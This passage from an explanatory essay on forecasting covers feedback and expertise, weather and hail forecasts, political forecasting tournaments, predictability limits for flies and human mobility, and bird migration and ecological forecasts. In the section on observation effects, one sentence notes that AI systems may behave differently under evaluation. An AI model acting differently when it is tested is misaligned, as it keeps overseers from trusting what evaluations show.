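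All three methods depend on the reference class. Japan's 1% comes from earthquakes around the world, which provide many cases but include faults very different from the Japan Trench. A forecaster could count only earthquakes in the trench, but then a single case could decide the result. If there had been 20 suitable earthquakes there and only the one in 2011 had been followed within a week by a much larger one, the estimate would be 5%. If that larger earthquake had come a week later, the estimate would be zero. With so few events, it is usually better to start with a broad class and adjust only for differences that have a known effect on the rate. If several reasonable classes give very different answers, the forecaster should report the whole range.

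## Checking how soon and how clearly outcomes come back

A long record of past events helps forecasters only if they find out how their own forecasts turned out. A doctor who sees a thousand patients a year but never hears what became of them learns little from seeing so many. The fourth check is therefore how soon the results of earlier forecasts reached the forecaster, how clear and how numerous they were, and whether some kinds of result never arrived.

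### How feedback produces skill

People and computer models learn from outcomes in broadly the same way, by comparing a forecast with what happened and changing something to make the next error smaller. When engineers train a machine-learning weather model, a program compares each prediction with the recorded weather and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. People build up a store of patterns in memory. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, cites an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. It also describes nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical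 literature.

Delay makes this kind of learning harder. Someone who makes one forecast a day, each about an outcome ten years away, will make about 3,650 forecasts before the first result arrives, and any flaw in the method will affect all of them. By then the process being forecast may have changed, so the lesson may no longer apply.

Results can also be unclear. A rain gauge shows whether it rained, but as Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a patient had the diagnosed condition. In an emergency room, the treatment affects the outcome. If the patient recovers, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient might have recovered anyway.

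The smaller the error in a forecaster's stated confidence, the more results it takes to detect. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. By the likelihood-ratio method used above for earthquake rates, it takes about 20 results to detect an error that large. If someone who says 90% is right 85% of the time, it takes about 245. A person who makes one such forecast a year would need about 20 years to detect even the larger error.

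Finally, some results may never reach the forecaster. Suppose 70 out of 100 job applicants would do well, and a manager hires 20 of the 100 after interviews that reveal nothing about who will. About 14 of the 20 will do well, and the manager may credit the interviews. The manager won't see that about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, the same 70%. A model trained on a bank's past loans has a similar problem, because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

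Sales figures can also leave out part of the outcome. Suppose demand for a product is 80, 100 and 120 in three successive months and a shop stocks 100 each month. It sells 80, 100 and 100, an average of 93. If the manager takes 93 as the estimate of demand and stocks only that many, the same demand will produce average sales of 89, and the estimate will keep falling. Larrick and Feiler report that people underestimate demand in this situation even when they have studied the principles of stock management and have a financial reason to be accurate.

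### Shanteau's comparison of professions

By 1992, studies of decision-making had portrayed experts as error-prone, while studies in cognitive science had portrayed them as highly competent. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the two groups of researchers had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

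Shanteau's review found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He then looked for features of the tasks that separated the two groups:

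| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
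| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem can be split into parts | Problem cannot be split |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

The table works as a checklist, and Armstrong and Sotala later used it to assess predictions about AI. It can't show how much each feature matters, because the features tend to occur together and Shanteau had only 21 professions to compare. Some features may also result from success, since decision aids, for example, become common once people understand a problem well enough to build them. A field doesn't need every feature in the left column either. The atmosphere changes constantly, and meteorologists still forecast it well.

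The lists also mix forecasting with other kinds of judgment. A livestock judge assesses an animal in front of them, while an admissions officer has to predict how a teenager will do over several years. That difference may explain part of the contrast between the professions.

### Valid environments and wicked ones

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein the successes of firefighters and other experienced professionals, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues reliably linked to outcomes, which they call *validity*, and the expert must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

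Stock traders show why the second condition isn't enough. They learn the result of every trade quickly and exactly, and they can make thousands of trades. But share prices, like the exchange rates discussed earlier, adjust at once to anything people can predict, which leaves traders almost no pattern to learn. Larrick and Feiler point out that analysts can use a company's earnings to estimate what its shares should be worth, but can't reliably predict how the price will change.

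Burning buildings usually give signs before they collapse, and experienced fire commanders learn to read them. A skyscraper with unexpected damage to its frame's heat shielding may also give signs, but the commander has had no chance to learn them.

An activity can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker has high validity in this sense because good bets win more often in the long run, even though any one of them can lose.

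Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for skill that covers only part of a profession's work. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he still felt sure about each new candidate.

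The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if feedback is quick, clear and accurate, and *wicked* if it is likely to teach the wrong lesson. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

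This physician got clear, frequent feedback. He would also have passed the first check, because his forecasts would have scored far better than the base rate. But no one could have told from the score that he was causing the outcome. Another doctor could have found this out by recording the physician's hunches but keeping him away from half of the patients he named.

Statistics can sometimes succeed where personal experience fails. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of a formula. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein explain that a formula can draw on weak cues from many cases and apply them the same way every time, which people find difficult. A formula still needs a measurable outcome, many similar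 cases and fairly stable conditions.

### What weather forecasters have learned

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who learn well from feedback. The US National Weather Service began giving the chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time, which Larrick and Feiler cite as nearly perfect calibration. Experienced bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are also well calibrated.

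Weather forecasters have advantages besides feedback, so this success doesn't prove that feedback was the cause. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. They listed good information and guidance from a computer model among the reasons. The human forecasters beat that model and did about as well as a simple statistical formula. Performance differed much more between tasks than between forecasters.

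One way to reduce the effect of such advantages is to give the same forecasters a familiar and an unfamiliar question about the same weather. Murphy and Winkler did this with 14 forecasters in St. Louis during the winter of 1972–73. On about 770 occasions, the forecasters gave three figures:

- the average chance of rain at a single point, which was the probability they published every day;
- the share of the city's area they expected to get rain;
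- the chance that rain would fall anywhere in the area.

The first two figures should be equal, and they were 93% of the time. The third should normally be higher than the chance at any one place, since rain can miss one gauge and hit another. But 89% of the time the forecasters gave the same figure as for the wettest of five gauges, and another 8% of the time they gave a lower one, which can't be right.

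The forecasters may have repeated their familiar number for every question, which is right for the share of the area that gets rain but wrong for the chance of rain anywhere in it. The error may have been small, because winter rain tends to be widespread, but Murphy and Winkler had not yet compared the forecasts with actual rainfall. Even so, years of forecasting one kind of probability had not taught the forecasters to forecast a closely related one.

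### Why the hail forecasts did badly

*Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reprints a 1989 experiment by Stewart and colleagues on a harder problem. Seven research meteorologists each received six radar measurements for each of 75 storm observations and estimated the chance of hail within the next 30 minutes. They also estimated the chance of severe hail, with stones more than three quarters of an inch across.

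Ten of the meteorologists' 14 skill scores were negative. The best was 0.087, for severe hail, and the worst was −1.02, for hail of any size. Yet their forecasts agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.86 between any two meteorologists. They were also mostly consistent when the researchers showed them 25 of the cases again without telling them. Agreement and consistency are therefore poor evidence of skill, which has to be checked against a record of outcomes.

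As with Finley's tornado forecasts, poor calibration accounted for most of the lost skill. Hail followed 11 of the 75 observations, or 15%. We can calculate from the published bias figures that the meteorologist who scored −1.02 gave hail an average chance of about 47%, and another who scored −0.88 gave it about 51%. Without the calibration errors, all seven would have had positive skill, between 0.13 and 0.23 for hail of any size. The meteorologists therefore differed much more in calibration than in their ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones.

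The experiment probably understates how well the forecasters could do at work. They complained that they couldn't see how each storm was developing, and some hail may have gone unreported. Unreported hail also makes it harder for forecasters to learn from experience, because some correct warnings look like false alarms, as some of Finley's may have.

### When feedback helps in training

Training experiments can separate the effect of feedback from the other advantages that weather forecasters have. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them a detailed summary of their performance after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first summary. The improvement carried over partly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

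Single outcomes seem to help much less. Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992). Telling forecasters only what had happened made very little difference, but showing them how their stated probabilities compared with how often the events occurred improved their calibration. Feedback about resolution, the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones, did not improve it.

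Hammond, Summers and Deane found that outcome feedback after each case could even worsen the performance of people learning to combine several imperfect cues (*Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, 1973). One likely reason is that people change a good rule whenever it fails. When a forecaster correctly gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten won't happen, and the forecaster should usually change nothing in response.

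Calibration is therefore easier to teach than discrimination, provided someone tallies the results. A few rounds of these summaries might have removed much of the hail forecasters' overforecasting. To get better at telling which storms would produce hail, they would probably have needed better measurements or a better understanding of hail.

### Whether long-range political forecasting is impossible

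Kahneman and Klein wrote that long-term forecasting of political events is "simply impossible". Their main evidence was Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which analysed about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts over roughly two decades. A typical question asked whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts hardly did better than if they had given each answer the same chance, and they did no better than well-informed newspaper readers.

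Kahneman and Klein attributed the failure to the environment. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. History would surely have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

This argument works well against detailed forecasts of a whole century, but it is weaker against long-range political forecasting in general, because some outcomes depend much less on such accidents. For example, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the border between Spain and Portugal will be in the same place in 25 years.

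A tie between experts and newspaper readers also shows only that expertise added little. Both groups might forecast badly, or both might already know most of what can be known. In Tetlock's study, simple statistical extrapolations did better than the experts, so at least some outcomes were partly predictable. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas tend to beat people when cues are weak but real.

Later forecasting tournaments gave people better conditions for learning. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes four tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of people gave probabilities for questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Most questions ran from a month to a year, and each had a clear deadline and a definite answer.

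Every year the organisers named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". They became more accurate the following year, which suggests skill, because the scores of people who had only been lucky should have fallen back towards the average. Working in teams probably helped too. The organisers grouped them with other top forecasters, and these teams shared more information and reviewed their mistakes more thoroughly than ordinary teams.

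Mellers and colleagues also cite a finding that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts on the same questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* questions the usual reading of this result because the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways, which may account for part of the gap. It is also unclear whether good general forecasters beat specialists in a well-defined field. The evidence that some forecasters are consistently better than others is stronger than the evidence that generalists are better than experts.

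None of this shows that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen tested that in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

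The specialists' advantage depended on a few events. The researchers calculated that it would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, but that a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it. They had also deliberately chosen to study things that change slowly. Their results are good evidence against the claim that all long-range political forecasts must fail, but they give little reason to trust a 25-year forecast about elections, alliances or revolutions.

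### Substitutes for slow feedback

When the outcome is years away, forecasters can test themselves on related questions that are answered sooner. To check a forecast that a country will have nuclear weapons by 2040, for example, they could forecast whether it will enrich uranium beyond a certain level next year. DellaVigna and Pope found that non-experts' accuracy on some forecasts of experimental results helped identify those who then beat the experts on others.

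Another version uses questions whose answers the organiser already knows. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed data from 530 experts who had answered 580 such questions from their own fields. The simplest way to combine the experts' answers is to average their middle estimates with equal weight. Combining their whole probability distributions with equal weight improved on this by 46%, and giving more weight to experts who had performed better raised the improvement to 65%.

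Both methods assume that skill on the test questions carries over to the question of interest, which is often doubtful when the lead times differ. Kahneman and Klein suggest that some professionals become overconfident because they receive plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones. The early event may also be a poor sign of the later one. For example, a government might enrich uranium as a bargaining tool and never intend to build a bomb. Tetlock and his co-authors propose that rival schools of thought agree in advance on which results would count for each side, which at least prevents people from choosing the indicator afterwards.

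Hindcasts provide results immediately, but the weather and earthquake examples above show how easily information from the test period can influence the model. Testing many models on the same data also makes a pass less convincing. If a researcher tries 20 useless models, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Running a final test on data that nobody has used before reduces this problem. People are harder to test this way than models because they usually know what happened.

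Forecasters can also break a distant event into steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. They may learn the results of the first steps within months. But multiplying the chances compounds small errors in the estimates. Estimating five steps at 80% each instead of 90% lowers the result from 59% to 33%. The result will also be too low if the event could happen by a route that nobody listed.

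Even with an accurate probability for each event, forecasters can't work out the chance that at least one will happen unless they know how the events are related. If there is a 30% chance of rain at each of five places, the chance of rain in at least one of them is 30% if they always get wet together and 83% if they are independent. It could reach 100% if rain in one place makes rain less likely in the others. The St. Louis forecasters could have had excellent feedback on their forecasts for every rain gauge and still got the combined chance wrong.

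Simulators and training cases let people practise on events that are too rare or dangerous to learn from directly. Pilots can practise many engine failures without crashing an aircraft. But they can learn from a simulator only what its designers already know about the aircraft. Nobody has yet observed what happens at the starting point of a great earthquake in the moments before it begins, so a simulator of those moments would give quick, clear feedback based on its designers' assumptions, which might be wrong.

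## Choosing between the individual and the group: animal behaviour

Feedback on animal behaviour can be very fast. A camera pointed at a fruit fly records about three changes of movement a second, so a forecaster can test thousands of predictions in an hour. Single animals are still hard to forecast more than a few moments ahead, because their behaviour depends on hunger, memory and attention, which an observer can't see. Forecasts for a large group are often much better than forecasts for any one member. The fifth check is therefore whether a forecast concerns an individual or a group and, for a group, whether its members act independently.

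### One fly's next movement

Berman, Bialek and Shaevitz (2016), in *Predictability and hierarchy in Drosophila behavior*, filmed 59 male fruit flies, each alone for an hour in a shallow, almost featureless arena. Their software sorted the movements into 117 recurring types, such as grooming the right wing, and recorded about 640,000 transitions between them.

A fly's present behaviour still helped, to a detectable degree, to predict its behaviour about 1,000 transitions later. In the simplest model of a sequence of movements, a *Markov model*, the next movement depends only on the present one, and the present behaviour would be almost no help in predicting behaviour more than about 30 transitions later. Berman and colleagues equate 1,000 transitions with roughly 20 minutes, although at the average rate in their recordings they would take only about six.

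Nothing in the arena changed during the hour, so the researchers concluded that the flies had internal states that lasted much longer than any single movement. For example, if hungry flies mostly walk and well-fed flies mostly groom, a fly that is grooming now is probably well fed. It will therefore probably be grooming in ten minutes too, whatever it does in between.

The most useful description of the present depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Knowing exactly which movement a fly is making helps predict its next few movements, but the broad category, such as walking or grooming the front of the body, is enough to predict its behaviour minutes ahead. Similarly, only broad statements about the weather remain accurate two weeks ahead.

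Detecting memory in an animal's behaviour doesn't necessarily make that behaviour easy to forecast. *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior* (2020) describes a model that predicts a walking fly's state at a given moment very well, but the model uses the states before and after that moment, and a forecaster has only the earlier ones.

Lebovich, Alisch and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of locomotor decisions in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured how early a single choice becomes predictable. They let flies walk for two hours in Y-shaped mazes, where a fly coming up one arm has to turn left or right at the junction. One fly turned right 69% of the time when it had been on the right side of a certain stretch of the arm, and 37% of the time when it had been on the left. If it used both sides equally often, always predicting a turn toward the side it had been on would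 be correct 66% of the time.

For most of the walk up the arm, the average gap between those two percentages was about 20 to 40 points, or an accuracy of 60% to 70% by the same calculation. Both rose sharply just before the junction. The flies crossed the middle of the arm 3.7 times on average after leaving the dead end, so many of them could still have turned either way. People walking through a virtual version of the maze showed a similar pattern.

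Recording brain activity makes some of the hidden state observable. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that activity in one region of a fly's brain predicts the direction of its future turns better than chance. Chance is a weak benchmark, because forecasts from video alone also beat it. A better test would be whether the brain recording improves on a forecast from the fly's position and recent movements.

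### Estimating the limit from past behaviour

If the best model predicts an animal's next location correctly 70% of the time, it helps to know whether the upper limit is 75% or 95%. Xu and colleagues argue that an estimate of this limit shows whether further work on a forecasting method is worthwhile. One way to estimate it uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.

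The relevant quantity is the entropy of the next step given everything that came before. Suppose a fox alternates hourly between its den and a meadow. The entropy is 0, because its past locations show where it will go next. Ignoring their order would give 1 bit, because the fox spends half its time in each place. Researchers estimate this entropy from a long record by checking how often the same sequences recur. The more often they recur, the lower the entropy.

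*Fano's inequality* turns the entropy into a limit on accuracy. If there are N possible places and the best possible forecast is right with probability Π, then the entropy H satisfies

H ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms on the right are the uncertainty about whether the forecast is correct. The last term is the greatest possible uncertainty about where the animal is if the forecast is wrong. As Π rises towards 1, the right-hand side shrinks to 0, so a forecast can't be very accurate when the entropy is high. The bound is the value of Π at which the two sides are equal.

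With two places, the last term disappears because log₂ 1 = 0. At Π = 0.9 the right-hand side is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits

If an animal's next location has an entropy of 0.47 bits, it can be predicted correctly at most about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 95% would require an entropy of 0.29 bits or less.

However, even the best possible forecaster may not be able to reach the bound. Suppose a fox has a 10% chance of changing places every hour. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, and predicting that it will stay where it is would be right 90% of the time, which is exactly the bound. Suppose a second fox's next location is certain in 53% of hours and a coin toss in the other 47%, and its past behaviour always shows which kind of hour is coming. Its entropy is also 0.47 bits, but the best possible forecaster would be right only 76.5% of the time.

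The best-known use of this method is *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu, Blumm and Barabási, 2010), which estimated people's hourly locations, to the nearest phone mast, from three months of mobile phone records for about 50,000 people. It found an entropy of about 0.8 bits for a typical person and a bound of 93% on predictability.

Later researchers criticised both the figure and the way people used it. Ikanovic and Mollgaard pointed out in 2017 that such high bounds mostly reflect people staying where they are from one hour to the next, as the first fox did. When they asked instead which place a person would go to next, the bound was 71%. In 2014 Smith and colleagues counted only the places a person could reach in the time available, which lowered the bound by 11 to 24%.

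A third criticism is that the estimated bound can also be too low. Kulkarni and colleagues discussed in 2019 why some forecasting models had apparently exceeded it, which should be impossible. Part of their explanation was that human movement, like the flies' behaviour, depends on what happened long before. A method that misses these long-range patterns will overestimate the entropy and so underestimate how accurate a forecast could be.

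Even a correct bound doesn't apply to forecasters who have other information, such as the person's diary. It also holds only if the person's habits stay the same, and Xu and colleagues mention natural disasters as one thing that changes how predictable people's movements are.

### When averaging helps

Forecasters can sometimes avoid hidden states by predicting what a group will do instead of what each individual will do. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, gave fruit flies a choice between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, and about 70% of the group chose the bright one. Someone who predicted "bright" for every fly would be wrong about 30% of the time, but could forecast quite closely what share of a similar group would choose the bright arm.

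To see when this works, suppose 1,000 birds are resting in a wood, and each has a 60% chance of leaving tonight. The best forecast for any one bird is "it will leave", which is right 60% of the time. If the birds decide independently, the number leaving will average 600, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 15.5

On about 95% of such nights, between 570 and 630 birds will leave. Some birds unexpectedly stay and others unexpectedly leave, so the forecasting errors largely cancel out.

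Now suppose the birds belong to five flocks of 200, and each flock does whatever its leader does. Each leader has a 60% chance of leaving, so every bird still has a 60% chance and the average is still 600. But the wood now contains only five independent decisions, and the number leaving must be a multiple of 200:

| How the birds decide | Average number leaving | Standard deviation | Nights when 570 to 630 leave |
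|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 600 | 15 | 95% |
| Five flocks follow five leaders | 600 | 219 | 35% |
| All follow one leader | 600 | 490 | 0% |

With five leaders, all 1,000 birds leave on about 8% of nights and none leave on 1%. With a single leader, the group is exactly as hard to forecast as one bird.

Even weak copying matters in a large group. If the correlation between any two birds' decisions is r, the standard deviation for n birds is

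√(n × 0.6 × 0.4 × [1 + (n − 1)r])

For 1,000 birds and a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number leaving is 51, more than three times the figure for independent birds. A larger flock would hardly make the share leaving more predictable, because even with a million birds it would typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points.

Real animals often copy each other without a fixed leader. Xu and colleagues give the example of birds and fish that stay close to their neighbours, match their direction and avoid collisions, which is enough to make the whole group move together. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) uses videos of 1,400 flies in groups of about nine. These flies respond strongly to one another, but the researchers who made the videos had activated neurons that cause courtship and aggression, so the videos don't show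 how much flies normally influence each other.

Copying makes a group's behaviour hard to forecast before the leaders decide but easy afterwards. Anyone who sees all five leaders take off knows that the rest of the group will soon leave the wood.

### Messages that spread by copying

People also copy each other, and social media records this copying in great detail. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would share a message on Twitter. They measured success by the proportion of variance explained, or R², which is a skill score for forecasts of quantities that uses the overall average as its benchmark.

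Even with information about the users, the content and how identical content had performed before, their best model explained less than half of the variance. An earlier model by Bakshy and colleagues explained about 34% of the variance for individual messages, but when they averaged over messages with similar forecasts, the predicted and actual numbers agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. Because that model was well calibrated, a marketing firm could use it to estimate roughly how a large batch of messages would perform, but not to predict which message would spread widely.

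Martin and colleagues describe success as a mixture of skill and luck. "Skill" includes every stable quality of the message and its author, and "luck" is the variation that would remain between equally good messages. If luck accounts for a fraction F of the variance, even a perfect model can't have an R² above 1 − F. A model with an R² below 0.5 may have missed something that matters, so luck doesn't necessarily account for the rest of the variance.

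To investigate this, they simulated messages spreading through an artificial network. Forecasts could be much more accurate if the forecaster knew each message's quality exactly and all messages were about equally good. Small errors in the estimated quality, or slight differences in quality between messages, made the limit on accuracy much lower. They concluded that the practical limit was probably close to what their model had achieved. This conclusion depends partly on how well the simulation represents real sharing, but probably no one could know a message's appeal exactly before people have read it.

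Some other researchers report much better results because they wait to see how a message does at first, a practice Martin and colleagues call "peeking". This is like watching the lead birds take off. A film studio can use the opening weekend to forecast total ticket sales and adjust its advertising, but by then it is too late to choose a different film.

### Bird migration forecasts

Group forecasts work better for migrating birds, even though the birds don't act independently. Many of them respond to the same weather, which meteorologists can measure and forecast. Suppose 90% of the 1,000 birds leave on warm nights and 30% on cold ones, and the two kinds of night are equally common. A forecaster who always predicts 600 departures will be wrong by about 300 every night, while one who knows whether the night will be warm will typically be wrong by 15 or fewer.

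Van Doren and Horton (2018), in *A continental system for forecasting bird migration*, used this dependence on weather to forecast migration across the United States. The country's 143 weather radars also detect birds, so their archive contained 23 years of spring migrations. They removed the scans that showed rain and trained a machine-learning model to use the weather, date and place to estimate the amount of migration at each height up to 3 km. Temperature was by far the most useful predictor.

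To test how far ahead the model could forecast, they replaced the observed weather with old weather forecasts:

| Weather used by the model | Variance in migration explained |
|---|---|
| Observed | 79% |
| Forecast 1 day ahead | 75% |
| Forecast 3 days ahead | 71% |
| Forecast 7 days ahead | 62% |

Some of the loss must come from the weather forecasts, whose errors grow with lead time. Even with observed weather, about a fifth of the variance remained unexplained. Adding the previous night's weather raised the explained variance only to 80.1%, and adding the migration observed that night raised it to 81.3%.

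These percentages overstate the skill of the forecasts, because the benchmark is the overall average even though far more birds fly in early May than in March. A fairer benchmark would be the usual amount of migration for the date, place and height. The model also tended to underestimate the largest movements, which matter most to people deciding when to switch off lights or wind turbines. Its uncertainty estimates were realistic, however, with 90.5% of observed values falling inside its 90% ranges. It also worked fairly well in places without a radar. When Van Doren and Horton left out each station in turn and forecast it from the others, the median R² was 0.72.

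BirdCast's current public system, described on its *Forecast Maps* page, applies this model to current weather forecasts and updates every six hours. It shows the migration expected about three hours after sunset. *Within‐Night Variation in Predictor Importance Highlights Dynamic Nature of Bird Migration* points out that such systems have generally ignored changes during the night. The forecasts now extend 16 days ahead, but Van Doren and Horton tested only up to seven. Day-by-day weather forecasts lose most of their value after about ten days, so the last few days of a migration forecast are probably little better than the seasonal average.

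BirdCast predicts how many birds will be in the air, not where they will land. In *What goes up must come down*, Burt, Morris and colleagues (2026) studied landings on Appledore Island, 10 km off the coast of Maine, where ornithologists catch birds in nets and put numbered bands on their legs. The researchers used the previous night's radar measurements and the weather to predict each day's catch. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that used only the previous day's catch, the date and how long the nets were open.

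They combined Brier scores as Lerch and colleagues had done, but for every size of catch instead of only the largest. The median skill was 0.25 in spring and 0.12 in autumn, and the forecasts beat the benchmark in 21 of 23 springs and 23 of 26 autumns. Radar improved most years' forecasts, but only by about 0.06 or 0.07. These scores are much lower than Van Doren and Horton's 79%, partly because the benchmark is harder to beat and partly because a single island is a much smaller target than a continent.

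Burt and colleagues suggest that autumn forecasts do worse because birds wait out bad weather and stay on the island longer, so the catch depends on several earlier nights. They found that the forecasts stopped improving after about three to six years of training data. More years of the same measurements would therefore help little, and better forecasts probably require new kinds of data, such as radio tracking that shows how long each bird stays.

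### Forecasting whole populations

Forecasting how many animals will live in a place next season is difficult for a different reason. Averaging over thousands of mice evens out individual differences, but not the effect of a hard winter that kills many of them at once. Each year provides only one outcome, however large the population.

The main public test of ecological forecasts is the NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge, named after the National Ecological Observatory Network, which monitors sites across the United States. Like the earthquake tests described above, it collects forecasts before anyone has the data. Since 2021, it has processed more than 82 million individual forecasts for 81 sites, according to *A guided tour through the cyberinfrastructure that supports the NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge*.

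In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) analysed the forecasts submitted in 2023 for seven lakes, from 1 to 30 days ahead. They compared the models with simple benchmarks, including the average for the same day of the year in earlier years. Only 10 of 29 models beat the benchmarks for water temperature, and 6 of 15 did for dissolved oxygen.

For water temperature, the advantage over the benchmarks shrank at longer lead times. It was greatest at lakes where conditions differed most from those of earlier years, because the historical average did badly there. A high skill score can therefore reflect a poor benchmark that year as well as a good model.

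These results concern the water rather than the animals in it. Animal numbers are likely to be harder to forecast because they also depend on births, deaths and other species. In a conference abstract (Ecological Forecasting Initiative, 2026), Beasley and colleagues describe a model that forecasts tick density in the eastern United States up to a year ahead. The number of mice was generally a poor predictor, although they had expected it to matter because young ticks feed on mice. Humidity and rainfall were more useful for young ticks but had no clear connection with adult survival. The abstract doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple benchmark, so we can't yet tell whether they are more accurate than one.

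Forecasts of West Nile virus, which mosquitoes pass between birds and people, have a mixed record. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* reports that in 2022 a combination of the teams' forecasts of severe human cases beat a benchmark based on past case numbers. A similar combination had failed to do so in 2020. The forecasters may have improved, but two seasons are too few to be sure.

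### How observation changes behaviour

Radar can track birds without disturbing them, but most other methods affect the animals. Wild monkeys usually flee from people at first, so researchers may visit a group for months until the monkeys stop reacting. This gradual loss of response to a repeated, harmless event is called *habituation*. A forecaster who used records from the early visits would mostly be predicting how frightened monkeys behave. Even after habituation, the monkeys' behaviour may not be natural, because leopards and other predators may stay away while observers are present.

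The fly experiments have a similar problem. Berman and colleagues sucked each fly into a tube to move it to the arena, then gave it five minutes to adapt before filming. If a fly's internal state can last 20 minutes, some flies may still have been reacting to the move early in the recording, and part of the long memory might be a slow recovery from handling. Comparing the first and second halves of the hour would help check this.

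Captivity also removes many of the things that influence an animal in the wild. The arena had no food, mates or predators, and every fly was a young male filmed in the morning at about 25 °C. Such controls make results easier to repeat, but they narrow the reference class. Even strict controls may not make results repeatable. In 1999 Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories, with equipment and procedures as similar as they could make them, and some results still differed.

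An animal can also be predictable in one setting and much less so in another. *Statistical structure of locomotion and its modulation by odors* describes flies that walked so distinctively that 30 seconds of data were enough to assign more than 85% of them to the correct behavioural group. But a fly's behaviour before an odour appeared only weakly predicted its behaviour while the odour was present. A forecaster who had tested a model only in clean air would have greatly overestimated how well it would work once the odour arrived. Tests of AI systems have the same problem when the systems behave differently under evaluation. The safest test uses outcomes from the setting where people will rely on the forecast, recorded with as little disturbance as possible.

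## Allowing for opponents and for effects of the forecast itself: games

Animals may react to an observer, but unlike people, they can't find out what a forecaster expects and do something else. The sixth check is therefore whether anyone can respond to the forecast, and whether it could change the outcome in some other way.

Games show this clearly because they seem ideal for forecasting in other respects. In chess the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the result is clear within hours. Past results are also plentiful, with more than a billion games played online in 2019 alone (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*). Yet even a perfectly calibrated forecast of a chess game usually leaves a lot of uncertainty.

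### What chess ratings predict

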